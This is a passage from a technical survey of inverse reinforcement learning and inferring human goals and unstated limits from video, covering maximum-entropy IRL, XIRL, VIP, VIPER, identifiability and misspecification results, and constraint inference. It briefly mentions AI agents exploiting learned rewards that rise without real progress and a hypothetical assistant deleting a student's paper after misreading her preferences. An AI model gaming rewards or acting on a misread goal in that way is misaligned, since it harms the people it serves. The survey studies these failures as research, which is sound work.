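Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes and tracks uncertainty. It uses the calculation from the last section, with reward functions in place of goals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) report in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 version uses the Boltzmann formula for each action. Suppose a step costs 1 and the puddle costs either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability. Someone for whom the puddle costs 1 would detour 27% of the time, and someone for whom it costs 4 would detour 88% of the time. A single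 detour therefore raises the probability that it costs 4 from 50% to 77%. The output is a probability for each reward function, so a robot could distinguish a well-supported preference from a guess. But the method cannot infer a reward function that the prior leaves out.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ · f(τ))

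The letter τ (tau) stands for a path from start to finish, and f(τ) lists its feature counts, such as four steps and one puddle. The letter θ (theta) stands for the list of weights that the method learns, so θ · f(τ) is the path's total reward. As before, a path's probability is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more point of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

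Many ways of assigning probabilities to paths would match the demonstrator's feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference among paths beyond what matching those counts requires.

To learn θ, you start with a guess and repeatedly compare the model with the demonstrations:

new θ = old θ + η × (observed feature counts − expected feature counts)

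The number η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment. In the puddle example, we fix the weight of a step at −1 because we can't tell from trips across a wet floor whether someone dislikes puddles or loves long walks. The puddle's weight starts at 0, and η is 1.

1. The straight path has a total reward of −4 and the way around −6. The model therefore gives the straight path a probability of 88%, and expects 0.88 puddles per trip.
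2. The woman averaged 0.1 puddles per trip, so the difference is 0.1 − 0.88 = −0.78.
3. The puddle's new weight is −0.78. The straight path now totals −4.78, and its probability falls to 77%.

More rounds bring the weight down to about −4.2, where the model correctly predicts one splash in ten trips. Once somebody mops the floor, the same weights make the straight path 88% likely. But a robot that always picks the highest-reward path will go straight every time.

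Working with whole paths also makes equally good routes equally likely, which the Boltzmann formula doesn't always do. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The Boltzmann formula gives each first road a probability of 50%, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

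Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments. The researchers described each route with 22 features, which measured its mileage on roads of each type, speed and width, and counted its turns of each kind. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations.

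| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning, an earlier method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann formula for each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over predicting the fastest route is modest, but the weights are easy to interpret. For example, the model learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each new road segment. Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, but none of the features measures stress, so the reward function includes it only to the extent that it makes drivers avoid certain kinds of road or turn.

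### When the demonstration is a video

A video of someone lifting a kettle contains only pixels, with no record of how hard each finger pressed and no list of features. The robot learning from it may also have a claw instead of hands.

One solution is to guess the missing actions. An *inverse dynamics model* estimates which action connects one frame with the next. A robot can learn one from records of its own movements, use it to guess the actions in the videos, and then clone those actions. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the results depend heavily on the quality of the guesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) tests a method that labels videos in this way, using simulated agents of several shapes that had to push blocks into a zone. The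 method did fairly well with videos of an agent of the same shape, but failed completely with videos of the others. Even when the guesses are right, cloning them yields a policy but not a reward function.

### Rewarding progress toward the last frame

A robot can learn from a demonstration without a record of the demonstrator's actions if it can measure how far along the task is. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, with similar lists for frames at the same stage of a task. The training doesn't require anyone to mark which frames correspond. It takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in a second video, and then finds that frame's closest match in the first. If this isn't the original frame, the training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the two.

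They then averaged the lists for the last frames of all the videos to get a goal, *g*, and defined the reward as follows:

r(s) = −(1/κ) · ‖φ(s) − g‖²

φ(s) is now the network's list of numbers for the current frame, ‖φ(s) − g‖² is its squared distance from the goal, and κ (kappa) only sets the scale. The reward is higher when the frame is closer to the goal.

In the main experiment, a simulated agent sweeps three pieces of debris into a zone. The four agents were three sticks of different lengths and a gripper, and each provided 1,000 successful demonstrations. The longest stick could sweep up all three pieces at once, while the gripper often had to move one at a time and took more than twice as long on average. Zakka and colleagues learned a reward from three of the agents and used it to train the fourth. The fourth agent did better with this reward than with the other learned rewards they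 tried.

XIRL does not meet the definition of "without language" because its network started from weights trained to sort photographs into named categories, although the method does not require such weights.

A reward for resembling the last frame of a demonstration reflects only what that frame shows. A picture of a full cup doesn't show whether the tea is hot. A robot that injured a cat while bringing the cup would still get the full reward at the end if the cat was out of shot. In one of Zakka and colleagues' examples, a robot arm hits a drawer instead of opening it and still gets a partial reward for having moved toward it. They present this as an advantage because partial rewards help a robot learn, but the drawer's owner might object more to the collision than to the drawer staying closed.

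The method also assumes that every video ends in success. If a fifth of the tea-making videos ended with a spill, the average last frame would partly show spilled tea. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) tries to remove this assumption.

XIRL needs many videos of the same task. *VIP* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people around the world doing many different things. Training uses no action data or descriptions. It treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and assigns a penalty of 1 for each moment before it. The network learns to represent frames as points, so that the distance between two frames reflects how long it takes to get from one to the other. A user then gives the robot a picture of the finished task, and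 each movement earns a reward equal to how much it reduces the distance to that picture.

This training assumes that people meant to reach whatever frame a clip ends on. If a clip stops as a cup slips from someone's hand, the falling cup counts as the goal. The assumption does limited harm because the user supplies the real goal and VIP only measures the distance to it. But the assumption also means that VIP does not estimate which goals people tend to have.

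Ma and colleagues tested VIP's reward in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera angles. Using this reward, a search program that tried out sequences of movements succeeded about 30% of the time in the easier of two settings. Letting it try more sequences raised this to 44%, but often worsened results with the best rival rewards. Those rewards could rise without any progress on the task, and a stronger search was better at finding such cases. This is close to fulfilling the request "look like this picture" in a literal but perverse way.

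They also tested VIP on a real robot arm, using about 20 demonstrations of each task, which this time included recorded actions. One policy copied all the actions equally, while the other gave more weight to actions that VIP rated as progress. The table shows success rates over ten attempts.

| Task | Equal weight | Weighted by progress |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50 | 100 |
| Push a bottle | 50 | 90 |
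| Place a melon | 10 | 60 |
| Fold a towel | 20 | 90 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference is large, and both policies used the same demonstrations and visual network. An estimate of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve can therefore help even a machine that mostly copies. VIP's closest rival, R3M, was trained on the same collection of videos but falls outside the definition because it was also trained on written descriptions of them.

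### Rewarding what a video predictor expects

Escontrela and colleagues reward the whole course of the behavior. Their method, VIPER, first trains a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts. It then trains an agent whose reward for each new frame is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

r = ln p(next frame | frames so far)

An agent that moves as the experts do earns a high reward because it produces frames to which the model assigns high probability. However, the most likely sequence can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is almost certain never to occur. Similarly, the most likely video may be one in which very little happens. Escontrela and colleagues therefore added an exploration bonus, without which the agents' behavior collapsed.

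The tests of VIPER covered 28 simulated tasks, including Atari games, walking and running, and work with a robot arm. In the Atari games and in walking and running, agents trained with VIPER came close to those trained on the real rewards. They did better than those agents on the robot arm tasks, where the real rewards were very sparse. After the model was trained on videos of two kinds of robot arm doing different but overlapping sets of tasks, its predictions were also good enough to train one arm on a task that only the other arm had done in the videos.

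However, the expert demonstrations came from software rather than people. Most came from agents that had already learned from the real reward, and the researchers kept only the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 runs for each task. For the robot arm, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene produced the videos. The models that covered several tasks also received a numerical tag identifying the task in each video. Like the labels that Doering and colleagues used, these tags provide some of the information that a caption would.

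VIPER's reward reflects everything in the footage, whether or not the experts cared about it. In the Pong videos, the opponent's score was always zero. When an agent in training let the opponent score, the scoreboard showed a number that never appeared in the videos, and the agent began to behave erratically. Covering the scoreboard made it more stable. With the robot arm, neighboring frames looked so similar that the model gave high probability to standing still, so the agents hardly moved until the researchers trained the model on every fourth frame. The reward also omits anything the model fails to represent, which can include the ball in Breakout if the picture is compressed too coarsely.

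For a household robot, this kind of reward has an advantage over resemblance to the last frame. People in home videos rarely step on cats, so a good predictor would assign that a low probability and therefore a low reward. But it would also give a low reward to anything people seldom do on camera, such as putting out a kitchen fire. The reward measures how common an event is, so it does not distinguish what people avoid from what rarely comes up.

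### Values for many possible intentions

Ghosh and colleagues model many possible intentions instead of settling on one reward function. They train a network to estimate V(s, s₊, z), which is how likely someone in situation *s* is to reach outcome s₊ if they act on intention *z*. In their experiments, each intention is to reach some situation that appears in the data.

The videos don't reveal anyone's intention, so the training covers many possible ones. For each step in a video, the algorithm picks a possible intention and uses the network's current estimates to check whether the step brought that outcome closer. If so, the step counts more heavily as an example of pursuing that intention. In the corridor, a step to the left would count as a good example of going to the kettle or the phone, and a poor one of going to the fridge. The method can also give more weight to a step that worked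 out well only by chance, though Ghosh and colleagues found that this was not a major problem in their tests.

In one test, an agent had to learn to reach a corner of a maze. The network first learned from a million frames of movement without actions or rewards. The agent then learned from 250,000 steps that included actions and rewards. It scored 0.66 and 0.75 on the two versions of a medium-sized maze, compared with 0.45 on both without the first stage. An agent that had actions and rewards for all the data scored 0.75 on both.

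The researchers also collected about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games. The footage had shifted colors and text overlays, and one video was a phone recording of a screen. After a further 30 minutes of play with recorded actions, agents starting from this network did better in three of the four games than those starting from rival methods.

The network learns what people could bring about, and roughly how, for a huge number of goals, but not which of those goals anyone has. In every test, the experimenters supplied the reward afterwards. A network like this could in principle supply the values that inverse planning needs to infer a goal, without a programmer describing the scene, but Ghosh and colleagues did not try this.

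### Text in newer systems

Research on learning from human video has since moved toward larger models, many of which use text. UniPi, an earlier and well-known system, falls outside the definition because it plans by generating a video from a written instruction. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard *world-action model* as one that takes a language instruction and predicts a robot's actions together with the frames that will follow. Models of this form also fall outside the definition because they use language.

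Park and colleagues' system, WATCH, takes the newer approach. Given one person's demonstration of a task, it must predict another person's actions and future video frames, starting from the second person's view. Because the two scenes look different, it cannot do this by copying the demonstration's frames. A model trained this way and then on robot data succeeded on 68.3% of a set of robot tasks, compared with 40.9% without the first stage of training. With a newer base model, the first stage raised success from 59.8% to 77.7%.

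One analysis suggests that WATCH gets information about the task from the demonstration. Its prediction error rose from 0.0322 to 0.0367 when the researchers swapped in a demonstration of a different task. When they instead used a similar movement from another video collection, the error rose only to 0.0335, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the model also receives a written description of the task, and the researchers paired videos using a classification of tasks by meaning. A language-free version would have to pair videos by movement alone.

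Some developers still train on video without language. V-JEPA 2, from 2025, for example, is trained to predict video, but this training does not produce a reward function, so somebody still has to specify the robot's goal.

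## When different goals explain the same behavior

Every method so far produces an answer, but a different answer may fit the same behavior equally well. Goals are *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out one answer. Premise 1 requires people's goals to be identifiable from video of their behavior, at least for an ideal observer. Whether they are depends on how much the observer already knows about how people plan.

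### What perfect planning leaves open

In the easiest case, the woman in the corridor never makes a mistake, and the observer knows it. The all-zero reward function from the last section still fits whatever she does, because it makes every action equally good. Doubling all her rewards also doesn't change which actions are best for her.

A less obvious ambiguity, known as *potential shaping*, comes from rewards that cancel out over time. Give every situation *s* any number you like, Φ(s), and add this to the reward for moving from *s* to the next situation s′:

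γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of waiting. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 at position 2 and zero everywhere else. She gains an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for stepping onto position 2 and loses 5 for stepping off. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the gain. If she stays there forever, she loses 0.5 per step, which also totals 4.5 after discounting. Her best policy therefore stays the same, and nobody could tell from a film of it whether she has this liking for arriving at position 2.

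Chance events create a similar problem. Suppose she carries a full cup over a ridge in the floor, and it spills half the time. If the reward is 4 for a dry crossing and −2 for a spill, the average is 1. Swapping the two rewards gives the same average, so she will behave the same way as long as the odds stay even. If an outcome never happens, its reward could be any number without changing her behavior.

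Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and shifts of reward between outcomes that keep the average the same. A robot that has learned the wrong one of two such functions can still serve the woman perfectly in her own corridor, because it agrees with her about which of any two plans is better.

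Her mistakes can help the observer distinguish between possible goals. A perfect planner standing at position 3 goes to the kettle whether it is worth 10 to her or 100, so her behavior shows which plan she ranks highest but not how she ranks the rest. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula sometimes goes to the fridge, and how often depends on how much worse she thinks it is. If the observer has the formula right, her policy reveals her whole ranking.

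This guarantee holds only while the environment stays the same. The robot can safely start from a different position, but Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard assumptions about planning guarantees the right plans once actions have different consequences or the discount factor changes. If somebody sands down the ridge and the cup stops spilling, a crossing is worth 4 under one reward function and −2 under the other, so a robot with the first would bring the tea and a robot with the second would stay put. With a γ of 0.5, a robot gains 4.5 by stepping onto position 2 and loses only 2.5 by stepping off again, so it may well detour to position 2, where the cat is sleeping.

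More varied film reduces the ambiguity. An observer who has watched the woman on both floors can tell how she feels about spills. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that combining several environments helps in this way. If people planned perfectly and the film covered enough different circumstances, premise 1 would be close to true.

### When the observer doesn't know how she plans

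People do make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can't do this. Their argument has three premises:

1. Behavior reveals at most a person's policy, so it shows only which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that policy.
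2. Many such pairs exist, and their reward functions are very different.
3. Choosing the simplest pair does not pick out the true one.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing from more video.

The corridor illustrates the second. A woman who wants the kettle, with β = 1, steps left 88% of the time. If she instead wants the fridge and β = −1, she tends to choose the worse step, which is again to the left, and the formula still gives 88%. The two probabilities match everywhere between the kettle and the fridge, so an observer can't tell which explanation is right, however long she walks there.

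An observer could tell them apart by moving the fridge next to the kettle, since one woman would then walk toward both and the other away from both. But no rearrangement would distinguish a tea lover from a woman whose rewards all have the opposite sign, so that she hates tea, and whose planner reverses the signs again before it plans. The two reversals cancel, so she would do exactly what the tea lover does in every possible kitchen, including drinking the tea.

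Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. One pair of reward function and planner combines a reward of zero everywhere with a list of everything the person does. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so she never makes a mistake. A robot with no way to choose among these pairs could do a lot of harm. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

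Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The third premise is that choosing the simplest pair won't work here. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program that generates the woman's behavior needs only a little more code to produce one of the silly pairs above. The pair we would consider true is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program can produce the right prices without specifying which part of each price was a mistake.

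The least secure part of the argument is the claim that the true pair is more complex. An anonymous reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that the submitted draft assumed this without justifying it. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing, but the published version still presents the claim as a conjecture. One reason to doubt it is that if people's brains really contain something like wants and something like a planner, the shortest program for their behavior may contain them too. In that case, no alternative would be shorter than the true pair, even though the true pair is long.

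Even so, favoring simpler programs would do little to rule out the tea hater. Her program is the tea lover's with a few extra symbols to reverse the signs, though the exact number depends on the programming language. The two women also always behave identically, so an observer who starts out unsure which of them it is watching will stay unsure however much evidence it sees.

A programmer can rule out the tea hater, whom nobody seriously believes in, by assuming that people generally pursue what they want. But the same freedom causes trouble in cases where people do disagree. A commenter on the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which discusses the paper, gives the example of someone who drinks coffee. She may want it, or she may want to give it up and drink it out of weakness. One could even argue that she wants heroin, since she would seek it out if she tried it, and that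 her mistake is not trying it. All three accounts can fit her behavior if each includes its own theory of her errors.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

Anyone who builds a machine to infer goals must therefore assume something about how people plan, and that assumption will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification* means that the assumed relationship between what people want and what they do differs from the real one.

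Methods differ in how much mismatch they can tolerate between the behavior they assume and the person's actual behavior. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper shows that a method that assumes perfect planning tolerates none. A method that assumes the Boltzmann formula will still find the person's best policy if, in every situation, she takes the best action more often than any other. To recover her ranking of all policies, it needs her to follow the formula itself, although the observer may have the wrong β as long as both values are positive. Both conditions allow for occasional slips, but a habit such as turning the wrong way at the same spot most mornings violates them.

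The observer also has to get the discount factor and the consequences of actions exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that any error in either, however small, can leave the learned reward function about 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum distance. They describe 0.5 as very large. In 2023, they had presumed that a small error would do only limited damage.

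The canceling rewards at position 2 explain how this can happen. If γ is 0.9, a Φ of 5,000 fits the woman's behavior just as well as a Φ of 5, so a learner could end up with either. But suppose the true γ is 0.91. The reward for stepping onto position 2 is still 4,500, while the discounted penalty for stepping off is now 0.91 × 5,000 = 4,550. The difference of 50 is five times the kettle's value to her, so avoiding position 2 would dominate the robot's plans. Published estimates of people's discount factors vary by far more than 0.01.

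That is a worst case, and a learner biased toward small rewards might never choose such a function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their results, as long as the true reward function isn't excluded.

They also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can produce errors close to the maximum of 1. For example, if the woman turns left 50.1% of the time, she slightly prefers the kettle, and if she turns left 49.9% of the time, she slightly prefers the fridge. An observer with limited film could easily confuse the two. The scale ignores the strength of a preference, so this mistake counts as a huge error even though she would hardly mind which one the robot brought.

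Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too describe a worst case, in which the error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible, even though the person's behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. This can happen for some tasks, but only if the person behaves oddly at exactly the moments the observer happened to record. Under a condition called log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition roughly means that somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. It seems natural, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

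One experiment used three simulated mazes where a walker could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a more valuable goal. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a direction the walker hadn't chosen. An observer had to infer what the goal was worth to a walker who underestimated that chance or cared too little about later rewards. Small errors in the observer's model of the walker led to small errors in the inferred value.

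The last test used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to copy them, then mixed it in increasing proportions into a model that assumed near-perfect play. As the model came closer to the players' real behavior, the observer's estimate of the pad's location became more accurate.

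Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume there is only one best-fitting reward function, which is rarely true. They add that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. This second objection has little force in Lunar Lander, where the only unknown is the landing pad's position on the screen. The first matters more, because the experiment removes the ambiguity that makes the general problem hard. The experimenters also placed the pad themselves, so they knew the goal when they studied people's errors. The result is good evidence that better models of people help in inferring their goals, but it doesn't show how a machine could learn such a model by watching people whose goals it doesn't know.

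### Knowing people's mistakes in advance

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes that did not come from observation. A machine could in principle have the same assumptions.

But the agreement has limits. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side. Shared assumptions may be enough to tell that somebody wants tea, but perhaps not whether she really wants to give up coffee.

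Another option is to model the mistakes that psychologists have already identified. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people's mistakes are random can't tell whether she wanted to finish earlier or later than she did. An observer who knows how often people underestimate the time a task will take can guess that she wanted to finish earlier.

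Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built a model in 2016 of people who give too much weight to immediate rewards. Most people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes, some take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Shah and colleagues simulated two walkers with this weakness. A "naive" walker sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. A "sophisticated" walker expects to be tempted and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward. An observer who assumes good planning could wrongly conclude that the naive walker preferred the small reward and that the sophisticated one disliked it.

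The observer also has to choose the right bias. If it applies the model of immediate rewards to the student, it may infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that deletes her unfinished paper so she can enjoy writing it again.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much such errors hurt inference, using simulated people with various biases. Modeling a biased person with the Boltzmann formula could be worse than ignoring her behavior and keeping the prior. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that used the Boltzmann formula.

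Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one. They simulated a driver with one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in all four cases, so watching it removed only about 0.3% of the observer's uncertainty. A driver that planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, so watching it removed about half the uncertainty.

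This is good evidence that irrational behavior can be informative. It is a weaker reply to Mindermann and Armstrong, because the observer knew exactly how many steps ahead the driver planned. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an observer needs a precise model of the bias to get this benefit.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias by having a neural network learn the planner. They generated small grid worlds with seven rewards in each and simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator, including the naive and sophisticated walkers, a flawless planner, and noisy versions of each. They assumed that each demonstrator planned the same way in every world.

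That assumption wasn't enough, because a network that learns both the planner and the rewards from scratch could equally well infer that the demonstrator is trying to get as little reward as possible, like the tea hater. Shah and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they first trained the network on 7,000 worlds along with their true rewards. In the other, they provided no true rewards but started the network as a nearly flawless planner, then let it adjust to the demonstrator.

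The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that a good planner earned using the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often the network correctly predicted a flawless demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

| How the observer got its planner | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, flawless demonstrator | Actions predicted, flawless demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
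| Assumed flawless planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Assumed the Boltzmann formula | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Learned it from worlds with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Learned it, starting from nearly flawless planning | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Learned it from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |

On average, both remedies did better than a fixed assumption. But the gain was smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner instead of an exact planner, which scored 98.1% with the flawless demonstrator. The demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for real people's biases.

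The network that learned from scratch, shown in the last row, was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do and by far the worst at inferring what they wanted. Its reward score was 2.6% for all 12 demonstrators, so the rewards it inferred apparently depended little on which demonstrator it observed. A system can therefore be very good at predicting people without separating what they want from their mistakes.

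### Why a helper needs more than predictions

The separation can matter even when the predictions are good. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels, because the two theories predict the same result for every experiment. But a machine that tries to satisfy a person's wants may do very different things depending on which account of those wants it uses, even if the accounts make the same predictions.

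The difference between these explanations matters when the machine does something for her that she wouldn't have done herself. A robot that imitates the woman in the corridor needs only her policy, but a robot that helps her uses its own planner in place of hers, so the result depends on the reward function it has inferred. If it infers that she wants the kettle and that β is 1, it brings her the kettle. If it infers that she wants the fridge but keeps choosing the wrong direction, it leads her to the fridge. If it infers that she hates tea, it keeps tea away from her, and does so more effectively the better it plans.

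Two explanations that fit all the recorded behavior can also predict different behavior in a new situation, because real video never covers everything a person might do. The woman who walks around the puddle may dislike puddles, or the detour may have become a habit that she will continue when the floor is dry. If it is a habit, a robot fetching something for her should go straight across the dry floor, even though she wouldn't.

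A good enough predictor might foresee how she will react to the robot's help. If it predicts that she will push the vinegar away, the robot can bring her something else. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that people push away what they don't want, which is usually true of drinks and less reliably true of medicine.

### Which assumptions are needed, and whether they need words

Premise 1 is therefore false as it stands. Even with endless film of people's behavior, an observer couldn't determine what they want, because the film wouldn't establish how they plan. The premise becomes much more plausible if the observer assumes that people generally pursue what they want and that a person's way of planning stays much the same from one situation to the next. The observer also needs a rough idea of the mistakes people make and how they discount the future, and has to exclude reward functions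 with enormous canceling terms.

These assumptions don't have to come from language. A programmer can require β to be positive in one line of code and write a formula for the excessive pull of immediate rewards. The resulting system would still count as having learned without language, although those assumptions would come from the programmer, not the film. Language may have contributed indirectly, since researchers learn about some biases by asking people questions, such as whether they would prefer $100 now or $110 tomorrow.

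Training on text wouldn't remove the need for assumptions either. Asking for tea is also an action, and the tea hater would ask for it too. A listener has to assume that people usually ask for what they want, just as an observer has to assume that they usually walk toward it. Given that assumption, words can distinguish cases that look the same on video. The student who missed her deadline can tell someone that she had meant to finish two weeks earlier. A system without language would have to look for other signs, such as whether she starts her next paper sooner.

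## Which unstated limits behavior reveals

Premise 2 is that film of people's behavior would also reveal the conditions they never mention, such as leaving the cat alone. Testing it requires the assumptions that premise 1 needed, above all that people generally pursue what they want, because an observer couldn't infer limits without those assumptions either. Even with them, people's behavior reveals a limit only when they had some reason to cross it and didn't. If nobody could have crossed it, people who care about the limit behave exactly like people who don't.

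### Three detours around a sleeping cat

A woman makes tea every morning. The direct route to the kettle takes 4 units of effort and a detour takes 6. On some mornings, the cat is asleep on the direct route. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 compares two explanations of her behavior. Either she only wants tea, or she wants tea and considers disturbing the cat as bad as 6 more units of effort, which raises the direct route's total to 10 when the cat is there.

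| Where the cat is | What she does | Probability if she only wants tea | Probability if she also minds disturbing the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the direct route | Detour | 11.9% | 98.2% |
| On the direct route | Direct route | 88.1% | 1.8% |
| Elsewhere | Detour | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Elsewhere | Direct route | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Each detour around the cat favors the second account by about 8.2 to 1, and three detours together favor it by about 559 to 1. If the observer initially gave that account a 1% probability, three detours would raise it to about 85%. Walking straight through the cat once would favor the first account by 49 to 1.

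Watching her on mornings without the cat doesn't help decide between these two accounts, but it can rule out others. For instance, if she took the detour for the view from a window, she would also take it when the cat was elsewhere, so a few direct trips on those mornings would be strong evidence against that explanation.

A morning provides stronger evidence when the avoided option was more tempting. If the cat sleeps on the longer route instead, a woman who only wants tea will avoid it 88% of the time anyway. Each such morning favors the account in which she minds by only 1.14 to 1, so about 17 of them would provide as much evidence as a single detour. If there is only one route, the film contains no evidence of whether she minds.

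The detours reveal much less about how much she minds disturbing the cat. If she counted it as 60 instead of the original 6, she would take the detour almost 100% of the time instead of 98%, so each detour favors 60 over 6 by only about 1.02 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 would take about 254 detours. A robot that has to choose between disturbing the cat and taking a route 20 paces longer needs to distinguish these two cases, and could do so much faster by observing her on mornings when avoiding the cat required a long detour.

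### Rules inferred from routes not taken

*Constraint inference* looks for rules that forbid some situations or actions outright. Most versions take the person's goal as known and ask which rule would explain why she didn't reach it more cheaply. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built theirs on the maximum-entropy model, in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A rule *C* removes some paths, and the others share out the probability:

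P(demonstrations | C) = Π exp(R(τ)) / Z(C)^N

R(τ) is the reward of a demonstrated path, Π multiplies over the *N* demonstrations, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths the rule allows. The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so only Z(C) can change. The best rule therefore removes as much probability as possible without forbidding any path that somebody took. With the cat on the direct route, a rule against going that way removes a path with 88% probability and raises the probability of the detour from 12% to 100%.

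By this standard, the best rule forbids everything nobody did on film, such as opening the window. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple rule at a time and stopping when the next one barely improves the match with the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, a penalty that grows with the size of the forbidden set.

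Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated a reward function from walks across the empty floor, then gave the program the walks around the obstacle. It correctly found that people were avoiding something in the middle, though it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three others by mistake. The program used only people's positions, so this is direct evidence that a system without language can infer a physical limit from real human behavior. In a simulated world, however, it missed a ban on stepping diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so that move would have been rare even if it had been allowed.

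The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If the woman steps over the cat once in a hundred mornings, the program can't learn a rule against it. An observer that assumes she only prefers not to step over the cat would just adjust its probabilities.

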